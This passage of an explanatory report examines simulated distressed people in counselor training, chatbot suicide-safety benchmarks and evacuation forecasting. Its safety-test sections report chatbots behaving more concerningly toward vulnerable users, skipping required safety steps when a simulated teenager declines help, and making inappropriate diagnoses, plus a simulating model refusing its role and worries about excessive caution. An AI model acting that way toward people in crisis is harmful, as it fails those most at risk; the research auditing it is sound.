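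None of these studies followed trainees into conversations with real callers. The Trevor Project announced how many counselors it had trained with its simulator, but not whether they did better than earlier volunteers. Nobile and colleagues plan a randomized trial that would record patients' hospital readmissions and suicide attempts. Until someone completes a trial like that, no one will know how much simulated clients help people in crisis, or how much harm it does to make those simulated clients calmer.

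### A test of distress alone

No study here varied the client's distress while keeping the rest of the client the same, so the loss from restricting distress is an inference from what trainees miss when a client is too agreeable. The inference is fairly strong for following up a disclosure and repairing a mistake, because those exercises require a client who can be suicidal or hurt. It is weaker for resistance and slow disclosure, which designers can produce with simple rules like Ido's.

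A direct trial could give two groups of trainees clients with the same history and problems, one despairing and the other calm. Everyone would then counsel the same human actor, and raters who didn't know which client each trainee had practiced with would score the conversations. A standard formula gives the approximate number of trainees needed in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the client's distress had as large an effect as feedback had on the novices' empathy (d = 0.72), the trial would need about 30 trainees per group. For an effect of 0.4, it would need about 98 per group. Researchers could also adapt the classroom trial of CARE so that the system randomly sets the client's level of distress before each session.

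However, it is hard to keep everything else the same. Despair makes people say less and turn down help, so a trial that equalized these behaviors would remove part of the effect it was meant to measure. If the trial let them vary, nobody could tell whether a calm but stubborn client would have worked just as well. A third group could practice with that kind of client. If its members did as well as those who practiced with the despairing client, a restriction on simulated distress would do little harm to training, as long as designers made the calm clients stubborn.

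### Human actors and recorded calls

A crisis line could avoid simulated distress by having people play distressed clients. Human actors can be hurt by a clumsy remark, or at least act hurt, and can adjust to what the trainee says. Louie and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which practice with trained actors improved health-care students' communication skills and confidence.

The main constraint on live role-play is people's time. When trainers play the patient, practice has to be short and trainees can't repeat it often. In group courses, only a few people may get to practice while the others watch. The Trevor Project moved two conversations per volunteer to its simulator. If each took half an hour, training 1,000 volunteers this way saved about 1,000 hours of staff time. Fellow students are cheaper than trained actors, but they may be less convincing and can pass on bad habits.

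A crisis line could also have trainees learn basic skills with a calm simulated client and then practice responding to despair with staff. The professionals in Singapore thought their simulated client was suitable for early practice in skills such as paraphrasing and summarizing, but not sufficient preparation for real clients. But trainees would then have to ask about suicide for the first time in front of an instructor, without the private, repeatable practice that the Trevor Project's simulator offered.

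Recorded calls contain real distress, and playing one back doesn't make the caller go through it again. A trainer can stop the recording after a worrying remark, ask the trainees what they would say, and then play the counselor's reply. But recordings are better for learning to notice distress than for learning to respond to it, because the caller is answering the original counselor and trainees can't find out how the caller would have reacted to their own replies.

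Using recordings also means sharing some of the worst moments of people's lives, and someone in crisis is poorly placed to consent. The Trevor Project built Riley and Drew from transcripts of old training role-plays and did not use details from its conversations with young people. That avoided the privacy problem, but Maggi Price, who studies health care for transgender youth at Boston College, told Metz that a chatbot trained on simulated conversations might not represent a real person well.

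## Simulated vulnerable users in chatbot safety tests

Developers also test whether chatbots respond safely to people in crisis by having them talk to simulated ones. If a chatbot treats distressed people worse than calm ones, a test that uses only calm simulated users will make it look safer than it is. Several chatbots seem to have this fault. But the simulated users in current tests are often unrealistic even when nobody restricts their distress, so removing a restriction would not by itself make the tests accurate.

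The tests matter because many people in crisis already talk to chatbots. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, cite OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT. A developer can't ethically try out an untested chatbot on people in that state. Using a fixed list of alarming questions is safer, but people may mention suicide only in passing after many messages, and the questions on a list don't change in response to the chatbot's replies.

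### How VERA-MH runs a test

The mental-health company Spring Health developed VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe the current version in *VERA-MH*. A language model plays a person based on a profile with details such as age, money worries, recent triggers, past suicidal thoughts and how openly the person talks about them. It chats with the chatbot for up to 30 turns.

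Another model then judges the conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. The questions cover whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, was supportive and kept to the limits of an AI. The answers determine a rating in each area, from "best practice" to "high potential for harm". If the judge finds no sign of suicide risk, it marks the conversation "not relevant".

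Clinicians chose the mix of 100 profiles, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and 10 at no risk. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per profile, so 180 of the 200 conversations in a standard test involve a simulated user at some risk. Testing one chatbot costs about $220.

If a distress restriction kept every simulated user calm, the judge would mark nearly all the conversations "not relevant", and the developer would know something had gone wrong. A restriction that removed only the most desperate users would be harder to notice, because the results would still include plenty of ratings, though from the easier cases.

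The simulated users needed some correction even without a restriction. Early ones wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, put their states of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The designers told them to end the conversation if they felt they would get nothing more from it, and many then left in apparent frustration. A prompt can therefore produce some of the impatience that simulated users lack by default.

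### Whether the users matched their profiles

Bentley and colleagues checked an earlier version of VERA-MH with ten profiles. They generated 90 conversations with three models as the simulated users and three as the chatbots under test. Six Spring Health clinicians rated the conversations, with three assigned to each conversation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between an AI judge and the clinicians' majority view. The scoring was fairly reliable, although the four AI judges tested identified only 77–85% of the ratings that the clinicians put in the most harmful category.

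The simulated users were less reliable. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 71.6% of the time. Nearly all the other ratings were too low, so in about a quarter of all ratings the user seemed less suicidal than the designers intended. This is the opposite of the exaggeration in *The Average Patient*, possibly because a questionnaire asks about every symptom while a chat user can leave things out. Some profiles were also written for users who revealed little, and a clinician could reasonably underestimate their risk.

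The simulated users' level of disclosure matched the intended level in only 36.5% of ratings. Random guessing among the three levels would match about a third of the time. Most mismatches were off by one level, and the clinicians saw too much disclosure about as often as too little. A user who says "I want to die" is much easier to recognize as at risk than one who says that everyone will be fine without them, so a developer may think a chatbot has passed the hard version of the test when it was actually given an easier one.

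The clinicians gave the simulated users a median rating of 4 out of 5 for realism as people with mental health concerns, and 3 out of 5 for how they communicated. The most common complaint was repetition, which the designers have since tried to fix. Belli and colleagues warn against relying much on these ratings, because nobody has settled what the simulated users should resemble. Clinicians mostly know how people talk in therapy, and people tend to be more direct with a chatbot.

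In one of the 90 conversations, the model refused to play its part. One refusal does little harm, but a model that often refused to play people at immediate risk would remove the cases the test most needs. If the developer left those conversations out, this would have the same effect as a distress restriction.

### How chatbots treat vulnerable users

VERA-MH tests chatbots on people at risk and has few calm users for comparison. SIM-VAIL covers more kinds of mental illness and has a better comparison. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or approval for a risky action. Each of the 30 simulated users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, producing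 810 conversations of up to ten turns. An AI judge scored how concerning the chatbot's behavior was on a scale from 1 to 10.

The researchers also simulated psychologically healthy adults who wanted the same six things. The chatbots' behavior toward them was significantly less concerning, which suggests that a test using only healthy users would miss some of the failures. Keeping simulated users away from distress would limit a safety test in a similar way.

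In another experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues found the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7 and had a model rewrite the user's preceding message to be less heated. The chatbot then replied again to both the original and the rewritten message, and its replies to the rewritten one were much less concerning. Because both replies were new, the difference can't be explained by the first reply having been unusually bad by chance. But the rewrite could have changed what the user asked for as well as the mood, so distress may not account for all of the difference.

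A user can be vulnerable without being distressed. The chatbots did worst with psychosis and mania, and best with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A person in a manic episode may feel wonderful, so a restriction on fear, grief and pain might barely change the simulated manic users. It would be more likely to change the users who were depressed or afraid of being abandoned, and the chatbots' performance with those users fell between the two extremes.

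SIM-VAIL can't show how often chatbots fail real people, because its simulated users had instructions to look for safety failures and a conversation could end as soon as they found one. Clinicians rated its exchanges more realistic than VERA-MH's, giving them an average of 4.15 out of 5. But they rated single turns, so they could have missed problems that only appear across a conversation, such as a user repeating the same complaint for 20 turns.

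### Teenagers who decline help

The effect of distress is hard to isolate because simulated users react to the chatbot. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tests chatbots with simulated users who have delusions and follow one of three patterns of distress. The paper acknowledges that once distress enters the conversation, chatbots in different conditions are no longer responding to the same conversation history. A difference late in the conversation might come from something the chatbot said early on.

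*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots with simulated users aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, each with an opening message and facts for the teenager to reveal later. The model playing the teenager chooses the words, so it can respond to the chatbot while following the clinician's plan. The software copies the conversation to cover different reactions. When the chatbot offers help, for example, the teenager accepts in one copy and declines in the other. Adding these reactions turned the scenarios into 983 versions, which the researchers ran with 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations.

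When the simulated teenager declined help, the chatbots failed to deal properly with the teenager's emotional dependence on them 17.6 percentage points more often than when the teenager accepted it. Across all 22 safety criteria, the failure rate rose less, from 19.9% to 23.7%. When the teenager pushed back against a limit the chatbot had set, the chatbots made inappropriate mental health diagnoses 11.8 points more often. Telling the chatbots in their instructions that the user was a teenager reduced most of these effects.

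Mock and colleagues also looked at the reasoning that some chatbots wrote before replying. In 6% of cases, the reasoning identified a risk but put off or skipped a step that the test required, almost always because the simulated teenager had refused help. Tests with an agreeable simulated teenager would not have exposed this weakness.

A calm teenager can also decline help, so a distress restriction wouldn't necessarily remove these failures. A designer could add the refusal as a rule, as with the stubborn but calm clients for training counselors. But some dangers depend on what the teenager feels, and a simulated teenager who could never be suicidal would give no indirect signs of suicide risk. Without the extra instructions, the chatbots failed to respond properly to such signs in 52% of applicable cases, and the instructions didn't improve this.

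Clinicians rated the model that played the teenagers as "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five. No teenagers checked the messages, though they would probably be better judges than clinicians of how teenagers text.

### Missed failures in an invented chatbot

Suppose that a chatbot fails 1% of calm users and 20% of acutely distressed ones, and that 5% of its users are acutely distressed. These figures are invented. The true failure rate is:

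0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 0.95% + 1.00% = 1.95%

A test that uses only calm people gives a failure rate of 1%, about half the true rate. With 100,000 users, the developer would expect 1,000 failures and get 1,950. Distressed users would account for 1,000 of these, though they are one user in 20. Failures with these users are also likely to be the most harmful.

The calm-only test can also make the less safe chatbot look safer. Suppose a competitor fails 1.5% of calm users and 5% of distressed ones. Its true failure rate is about 1.7%, lower than the first chatbot's 1.95%, but it would look worse on the test because it fails more calm users. A company relying on the test would choose the chatbot that fails distressed users four times as often.

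Exaggerated distress can be just as misleading. If the simulated distressed users announce a suicide plan in their first message, the chatbot may recognize nearly all of them and fail only 4%. The measured failure rate would then be 0.95% + 0.05 × 4% = 1.15%. The test would include the right share of distressed people but miss the failures that happen when people only hint at their distress.

Exaggeration can also make a chatbot look worse. If the simulated users were so extreme that the chatbot failed 40% of them, the reported failure rate would be 2.95%. The developer might respond by making the chatbot more cautious, and it would then give a crisis number to people who were sad but not at risk whenever they mentioned a bad day. VERA-MH's ten no-risk profiles help to detect this excessive caution, because its judge lowers a chatbot's score for treating these users as if they were at risk.

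Including too many distressed people is easier to fix. If half the simulated users in the example were acutely distressed, the average failure rate would be 10.5%, but a developer who recorded the two groups separately could still calculate the 1.95% rate by weighting each group by its real share of users. This correction works only if the simulated people in each group behave like the real ones.

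### Customers who are too polite

The best evidence that simulated users make chatbots look good comes from customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play airline and shop customers dealing with the same AI agent, which had to complete tasks such as changing a booking. The people were paid and followed instructions, so they may have been more patient than customers with real problems.

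The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and in as many as 77.8% with simulated ones. Its failure rate was therefore 36.4% with people but only 22.2% in the simulation with the highest success rate, which missed about four in ten failures. A task counted as a success if the agent left the right records in a database. The human customers often disagreed with that assessment, but the agent still scored higher with simulated customers by the same standard.

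Simulated customers volunteered more details at the start than people did and were less accusatory. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages contained a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks", compared with 15.3% of the messages people wrote. In one task, the agent brought up the wrong booking. The person playing the customer replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologized and told the agent to add three bags to a booking for a different trip.

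Zhou and colleagues tried to make simulated customers more realistic on 50 tasks by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and become frustrated after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But messages with words for emotion or frustration also fell, from 1.3%, which had matched the human rate, to 0.7%. Overall, the simulated customers resembled people less than they had without these instructions. Asking for more distress doesn't reliably produce it, and counting emotional words can miss the impatience in a blunt reply.

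*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports a similar problem in ordinary chatbot conversations. Simulated users were easier to satisfy than real ones and gave much more positive feedback, consistent with the cheerfulness of other simulated chats. This makes it hard to use them to test how a chatbot responds to a displeased user.

Zhou and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to clinical conversations, and a customer annoyed about a refund is a poor stand-in for someone in despair. But the professionals in Singapore made much the same complaint about the distressed client simulated by GPT-4o.

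### Psychiatrists playing the patients

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), a group of Google and academic researchers, made the comparison in a clinical setting. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, they trained a small Gemini model to conduct a first psychiatric interview by having it practice on simulated patients, then tested it against the untrained version on 60 scenarios. In one version of the test, 32 psychiatrists played the patients and 15 others scored the transcripts. In another, language models played the patients and scored the transcripts.

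To separate the effect of the patient from that of the scorer, the researchers also had the AI scorer grade the interviews with psychiatrists. These are its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the psychiatrists' interviews compared with the simulated ones:

| | Psychiatrists as patients | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model's median number of turns | 60 | 16 |
| Untrained model's median number of turns | 8 | 8 |
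| Average improvement from training | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Both models scored higher with simulated patients, but the trained model's scores rose more, which made the benefit of training look about 60% larger. The simulation correctly showed that training helped, both overall and in every category of skill, but it was poor at showing which scenarios training had helped with most. The improvements on individual scenarios had a correlation of only 0.14 between the two kinds of patient, and the true correlation could be zero.

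The trained model had practiced with this simulator, so it may have learned how to get information out of it. The psychiatrists decided turn by turn whether the model had earned their trust before revealing important facts, and they may have been stricter than the simulator. The two settings also used different chat interfaces, and the researchers did not measure how much this affected interview length or scores.

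The simulator tracked whether the patient was being truthful and also the patient's mood, which could become anxious, frustrated or pessimistic. A lack of distress therefore does not obviously explain why its results differed from those of human role-play. Restoring distress to a restricted simulation would probably not be enough to make the two match.

Some of the most important patients in such a test don't sound distressed. In a separate set of 256 difficult simulated cases, the trained model failed to recommend sufficiently urgent care in 12.9%, most notably when the patient hid a crisis behind ordinary physical complaints. A filter on expressed distress might not affect these patients, since they say little that sounds desperate. But a restriction that stopped the simulating model from representing their despair could turn them into patients with only physical complaints, and the chatbot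 would pass because there was no hidden crisis to miss.

### Real transcripts

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports an audit by Slingshot AI researchers of 20,000 real rather than simulated conversations with Ash, the company's mental-health chatbot. According to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), an AI judge flagged 800 of them as showing a high risk of suicide or self-harm. Ash's safety classifier had already flagged 456 of those. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and agreed that 80 were high-risk.

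The 80 conversations are evidence of a gap in the classifier, but not necessarily of failures by Ash, because a chatbot can respond well to a suicidal person even if a separate classifier doesn't raise an alarm. The audit also shows that a developer needs many transcripts to find high-risk conversations. Even if the classifier was right about all 456, only 2.7% of the conversations were high-risk, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 27.

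Transcripts have two larger drawbacks. They exist only after people have used a chatbot, so the first users of a new one are exposed to any faults it has. Like recorded crisis calls, they also can't show how the person would have answered a different reply, so testing a new chatbot beyond its next reply still requires a simulated or human user.

Real transcripts could improve simulated users. Bentley and colleagues suggest using such transcripts to check how realistic the simulated users are and whether VERA-MH scores real and simulated conversations consistently. Transcripts could also show how open suicidal people are with chatbots, the trait on which VERA-MH's simulated users departed most from their instructions.

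### Clinicians in the user's role

Clinicians can play the distressed users, as actors can play clients for trainee counselors, but their time is expensive. Schmidgall and colleagues needed 47 psychiatrists for 120 interviews, while VERA-MH runs 200 conversations at little cost. The researchers also warn that psychiatrists may present symptoms in textbook patterns, whereas real patients are often confused about what is wrong with them.

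In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a clinician who plays a patient isn't really affected by the chatbot, so the test can't show whether a month of bad advice would make someone hopeless. They instead use simulated patients whose hopelessness and other inner states change during a course of therapy. But a rise in simulated hopelessness is only as informative as the model that produces it, and a real patient might have reacted differently.

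This approach detects a harmful chatbot by letting the simulated patient get worse, so it also conflicts with a welfare rule against distress. Such a rule would also hide some good therapy. Steenstra and colleagues point out that painful memories and temporary hopelessness can be part of recovery. A simulated patient who could never feel worse might give the same result whether the therapist helped with a painful memory or avoided it.

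A developer who wanted to limit simulated distress could have clinicians play the most distressed users and simulate the rest. If the invented chatbot's true failure rate with acutely distressed people is 20%, 60 role-played conversations would produce about 12 failures. The 95% margin of error on the measured rate would be roughly 10 percentage points either way. That is too imprecise to compare two similar chatbots, but precise enough to show that the 1% failure rate from a calm-only test didn't apply to people in crisis, provided that the clinicians played them realistically.

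## Forecasting conflict and evacuation

A calm simulated population could mislead people who plan for conflicts and disasters. People may leave home before a fire arrives because they are afraid, or refuse a deal that would benefit them because they are angry. A mediator who ignores that anger could wrongly expect a settlement.

In repeated games, models predict people's behavior much less accurately after post-training, though nobody knows how much of this decline has to do with anger. In evacuations, people's beliefs about the danger may matter more than their fear, and a simulator that adds fear can easily exaggerate panic.

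### Repeated games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of open models. Each pair had a base model and an "aligned" model, meaning a post-trained one from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. If they never agree, both get nothing.
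- In persuasion, a seller describes a product and a buyer decides whether to buy it. The game lasts 20 rounds, so the seller can gain or lose a reputation for honesty.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one item, and either can walk away.
- In the matrix games, each player chooses between two options for ten rounds, and a table gives the payoffs. One of these games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it.

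Each model was given the game so far and assigned a probability to each choice the person could make next. Shapira and colleagues measured how well these probabilities correlated with the real choices, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They excluded comparisons where either model put too much probability on irrelevant words or both predicted people poorly. Base models won 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons, nearly ten to one. With no exclusions, they won 380 of 480, about four to one.

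A model can win a comparison by a tiny margin, so these ratios don't show how much accuracy models lost in post-training. In bargaining, the base model's correlation was typically 0.22 higher among the smallest models and 0.36 higher among the largest. In the matrix games, the gap was only 0.04 to 0.11. Prompt format explains some of the base models' wins but not most, since they still won about five to one when both models were given the same text.

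Correlation is also unaffected by constant errors, so a model that put every chance of acceptance 20 percentage points too low would score the same as one without that error. The aligned models' main fault was therefore that they were worse at predicting which situations would lead people to accept or refuse.

### Where the aligned models did better

The result reversed when people played a game only once. On 2,416 one-shot matrix games, the aligned model won 57 of 71 comparisons. It also won 62 of 90 on choices between two lotteries, where there is no opponent at all. Even in the repeated games, aligned models won more often in the first round:

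| Game | First round (base wins to aligned wins) | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 to 61 | 82 to 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 to 39 | 56 to 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 to 30 | 31 to 8 |

The first-round leads in negotiation and persuasion are small enough to be due to chance, but the later reversal is too large for that.

Shapira and colleagues think post-training gives models a "normative bias". Developers reward answers that raters approve of, so the models come to predict behavior that people approve of. This helps when people behave roughly as theory recommends. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The aligned models' predictions were also closer to this equilibrium than the base models' were (0.41 against 0.28). It may also help that textbooks discuss such games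 at length. A game that has gone on for several rounds is less likely to resemble a textbook example.

If post-training had simply damaged the models, they should also have done worse on the one-shot games. Assistants did lose accuracy on risky choices in Psych-201, but that study's scoring penalized overconfidence, which has little effect on correlation.

### Retaliation at a cost

Suppose Alice and Bob have three rounds to divide $100, and the money loses 10% of its value after each round. Alice first offers Bob $40, and he refuses. He proposes an even split, and she refuses. By the last round, the money is worth $81, and Alice offers him $20. If Bob refuses, he loses $20 and Alice loses $61.

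A forecaster who expects reasonable play will predict that Bob accepts, because $20 is better than nothing and he can't get a better offer later. But Alice has just halved her first offer, and Bob may give up the $20 to stop her from getting $61. If 40 of 100 people in his position would refuse, the forecaster will predict no failed deals when there will be 40.

Earlier offers matter as much as the final one. If Alice had started at $5 and raised her offer to $20, perhaps only 15 people in 100 would refuse. The payoffs in the last round are the same in both cases, so a forecaster who looks only at payoffs can't predict the difference.

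Shapira and colleagues cite a formula for how reward training could make a model underestimate refusals:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

Here r is the reward for a response, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. Suppose a base model gives Bob a 40% chance of refusing, and the reward for refusing is 2β lower than the reward for accepting. Training multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(−2), or about 0.14, which cuts the chance of refusal to about 8%. This can't be the whole explanation, because if training cut the odds of refusal equally in every situation, the correlations might hardly change.

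### Whether anger explains the gap

The study recorded choices and did not measure emotions, so anger is only one possible explanation. Bob might refuse calmly because he thinks nobody should accept an unfair split. In an earlier round, he might refuse so that Alice sees he can't be pushed around. Some players of the Prisoner's Dilemma copy the other player's last move, which looks like revenge but doesn't require any feeling.

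These explanations are hard to separate in the persuasion game. Base models won 14.5 times as often as aligned ones when the seller knew the product's quality, but only 2.3 times as often when the seller didn't. A seller has to know the quality to lie about it, so the aligned models may have failed to predict how angry buyers would be at a liar. But they may instead have failed to predict that buyers would stop trusting a liar, which even a calm buyer would do.

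Using a prompt that described a player who follows gut feelings didn't help the aligned models. Base models beat them 102 to 4 in bargaining and negotiation, about the same as the 101 to 5 with the standard prompt. A better test would have players rate their anger after each offer. If the aligned models' extra errors were mostly in predicting angry players, anger would be a more likely explanation.

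These games also differ greatly from war. The players' opponents were language models, although the participants in the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games didn't know this. Someone who gets a bad offer in an online game is probably less angry than someone whose town has been shelled, and leaders also have to answer to their supporters. Still, a mediator who used an assistant to predict whether a faction would accept a ceasefire should worry most about its accuracy after months of broken promises, when the history is long and the aligned models in this study would be weakest.

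### FLARE

Researchers who study evacuations often use the Protective Action Decision Model, a theory of how people's perceptions of a threat and of their options shape what they do. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Perceptions to Decisions*, built a forecasting system called FLARE on this theory. They used surveys of people who had lived through the 2018 Carr Fire and the 2019 Kincade Fire in California, or the 2021 Marshall Fire in Colorado. FLARE predicts whether each person left in three steps:

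1. A statistical model finds the survey answers most closely related to how threatened people felt their lives and homes were.
2. A language model reads those answers and describes how the resident probably judged the danger of injury or death, then the danger to the home and neighborhood. It scores each from 1 to 5.
3. The language model reasons from these judgments to a yes or no, with the help of notes on its past mistakes about similar people.

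Chen and colleagues tested FLARE on residents it had not seen and compared it with simpler methods:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FLARE with Claude 3.5 | 89.5% |
| FLARE with GPT-4o | 81.6% |
| FLARE with o3-mini | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 73.8% |
| Random forest (a set of decision trees) | 73.5% |
| Hybrid choice model | 73.2% |
| Logistic regression | 69.7% |

About three quarters of the people surveyed had left, so always predicting "leave" would do about as well as the bottom four methods. But it would miss everyone who stayed. FLARE with GPT-4o identified 95.5% of them, partly because it predicted "stay" too often, including for many people who left.

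It is hard to judge from accuracy alone how well FLARE transfers to a new fire. When the researchers trained each method on the Marshall Fire and tested it on the Kincade Fire, the random forest predicted that everyone would leave and was right 80% of the time. FLARE scored 76.5% with Claude and 72.8% with GPT-4o, but it identified most of the people who stayed. A planner who wants to send help to those people would be better off with FLARE despite its lower accuracy.

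The researchers removed the perceived-threat part from the GPT-4o version to see how much it contributed. Accuracy fell from 81.6% to 76.8%, a difference of only about ten people in a test set of around 200 residents. Removing the notes on past mistakes reduced accuracy more, to 74.0%. The hybrid choice model also estimates perceived threat, but it beat only one of the three methods that don't, logistic regression.

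FLARE was also poor at predicting extreme judgments. When residents had rated the risk to their property at 5, the model usually gave it a 3. Chen and colleagues think extreme judgments often determine who leaves, so these errors could matter a lot in a fast-moving fire. The effect is similar to that of mildly restricting the model's distress, although nobody had done so.

FLARE does not have to simulate a frightened person to do this. The prompt for the threat summary includes the line "You are an expert at rational reasoning." A rule against simulating fear would probably leave FLARE's accuracy unchanged, as long as the model could still describe how residents judged the danger. But the surveys took place months after the fires, and people who fled may remember the danger as greater because they fled. Perceived threat could look more useful in these data than it would be in a live forecast.

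### Forecasts without perceived threat

Household details alone are a weak basis for predicting when people will evacuate. In *Characterizing and Predicting Wildfire Evacuation Behavior*, Polock, Dutta and Das (2026) surveyed 853 people in fire-prone parts of California, Colorado and Oregon. Using details such as vehicles, pets and previous evacuations, their best model predicted how people would travel with 89% accuracy, but whether they would leave early (within about 20 minutes) with only 62%. They suggest that timing depends on things the survey missed, such as smoke, distance to the fire and how much risk a person will tolerate.

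*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) reports a similar limit for hurricanes. Seven language-model methods used the demographic details of 189 people to predict their answers to a survey about Hurricane Milton, and the predictions were off by about one level on a five-point scale. According to the paper, people's preparations also depend on how threatened they feel, which a model can't work out from demographics.

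Other studies have begun to use *FLARE*'s approach. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026), for example, draws on it to simulate people in a wildfire. *FLARE* and these studies either test what people believe about a danger or leave that belief out, and none of them tests what fear adds to it.

### Judging a threat and fearing it

PreventionWeb's *Do I stay or do I go?* distinguishes cognitive risk perception, such as calmly concluding that a fire will reach the house by evening, from affective risk perception, such as being terrified of a storm that will miss.

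In *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?*, coastal US residents read about a hypothetical hurricane and said whether they would leave. The best predictors of their answers were whether they thought leaving would keep them safe and whether they thought they could get hurt at home. These beliefs explained much more of the variation in people's intentions than worry or fear did. A calm simulated resident who held the right beliefs might therefore give a fairly good forecast.

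But the participants were reading about an imaginary storm, presumably in safety. They may have underestimated how much fear would affect them if water were coming under the door, and people who intend to leave don't always do so.

Fear may also affect evacuation by changing what people believe. *Evacuate or social distance?* (2024) studied evacuation during Hurricane Laura, which struck during the COVID-19 pandemic. People's emotional responses to the hurricane and the virus were strongly related to how dangerous they judged each to be, and those judgments predicted whether they left. Judging the hurricane dangerous encouraged people to leave, while judging COVID-19 dangerous discouraged them. The researchers interpret the link between emotion and judgment as emotion affecting judgment, although judging a storm dangerous may also frighten people.

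If fear does change judgment, the accuracy lost by restricting distress depends on where the simulator gets its residents' beliefs. FLARE infers them from survey answers, which already reflect any effect fear had on the resident. A simulator given only a description of the resident and the storm has to generate the judgment itself. Without fear, its residents might regard a dangerous storm as a nuisance, much as the steered David described a death threat as "a bit of a bind".

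### Simulators that add fear

A simulator can represent judgment and fear separately. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling*, simulated pedestrians fleeing an attacker in a public plaza. A language model judges whether each pedestrian's situation is normal, uncertain or dangerous. A formula calculates fear, which rises to

fear = stimulus × (1 + (neuroticism − 50) / 100)

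unless it is already higher, up to a maximum of 1. If a stimulus has a strength of 0.7, an anxious pedestrian with a neuroticism score of 72 reaches a fear level of 0.85, while a calm one with a score of 30 reaches 0.56. Both can still judge the situation to be dangerous.

In the simulation, pedestrians who knew of a usable exit escaped in 89.5% of cases, compared with 1.05% for those who didn't. The software partly causes this gap, because it lets pedestrians walk only through places they have seen. Ma and colleagues did not run the simulation without fear, so the results can't show how much fear contributed.

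In *A Cognition-Emotion-Personality Framework for Modeling Human-Like Awareness and Behavior in Emergency Evacuations*, Lygizou, Zervas and colleagues (2026) used a rule-based simulator to model 30 people in a burning building, 30 times with fear and 30 times without it. More people escaped in the runs without fear, and people fell, were trampled or were injured only in the runs with fear.

The experiment mainly shows the effects of the rules its designers wrote for how fear disrupts people's memory, decisions and movement. Lygizou and colleagues did not compare either version with a real evacuation, so they did not test whether leaving out fear makes a forecast too optimistic. The version without fear could be the more accurate one.

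Panic can also appear in a simulation that has no rule for passing emotions from one person to another. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026), language models controlled the emotions of people in a simulated crowd, and alarm still spread outward from the first people to show it. Whether an ambiguous alarm set off a panic depended on the personalities in the crowd, and how emotion spread depended on the language model used. Durupinar says the simulation still needs to be checked against data from human crowds.

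### How often people panic

Research on real disasters gives forecasters reason to be careful about adding panic to simulations. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* cites the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center, whose studies of more than 500 events found that panic had very little practical importance. People usually panic only when the ways out are closing, nobody can help, flight seems to be the only hope and they think they are about to be trapped. Panic tends to involve few people and end quickly.

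In *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, Aguirre (2025) reviews research on emergency evacuations and concludes that most findings do not support the idea that crowds are irrational and herd-like. A minority of engineers and computer scientists still use this idea in their models.

People can be frightened without panicking. *Understanding mass panic and other collective responses to threat and disaster* (2005) finds that people in danger often help each other and typically look for familiar people and places instead of fleeing. They may leave too late to survive. A frightened father might drive toward the fire to collect his daughter from school. A simulator built on the assumption that fear makes people leave sooner would get both his timing and his direction wrong.

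Lygizou and colleagues describe a study by Philpot and Levine, who analyzed surveillance footage of an explosion in a subway car. Some passengers ran, while others froze, watched, collected their belongings or stayed seated to let others pass. Helpful behavior was more common than competitive behavior. Passengers were more likely to run if the people next to them ran, but their distance from the explosion made no clear difference.

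Crowds may help people cope. Researchers writing in Scientific American describe virtual-reality experiments on a fire in a London Underground station, along with research on real disasters, which found that people in an emergency often come to see themselves as a group and help each other. The researchers think "panic" better describes a frightened person who is alone. A simulator that models each resident separately could therefore miss the effect of other people, even if it gets each resident's fear right.

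Adding too much fear to a simulation can cause a larger error than leaving fear out. In the invented town from the first section, 38 of 100 residents leave after a flood warning, and a calm-only simulation predicts 20. Suppose another simulator frightens 70 residents instead of 30, and 90% of them leave, along with 20% of the calm ones. It would predict 63 + 6 = 69 departures, which is 31 too many, while the calm-only prediction is 18 too few.

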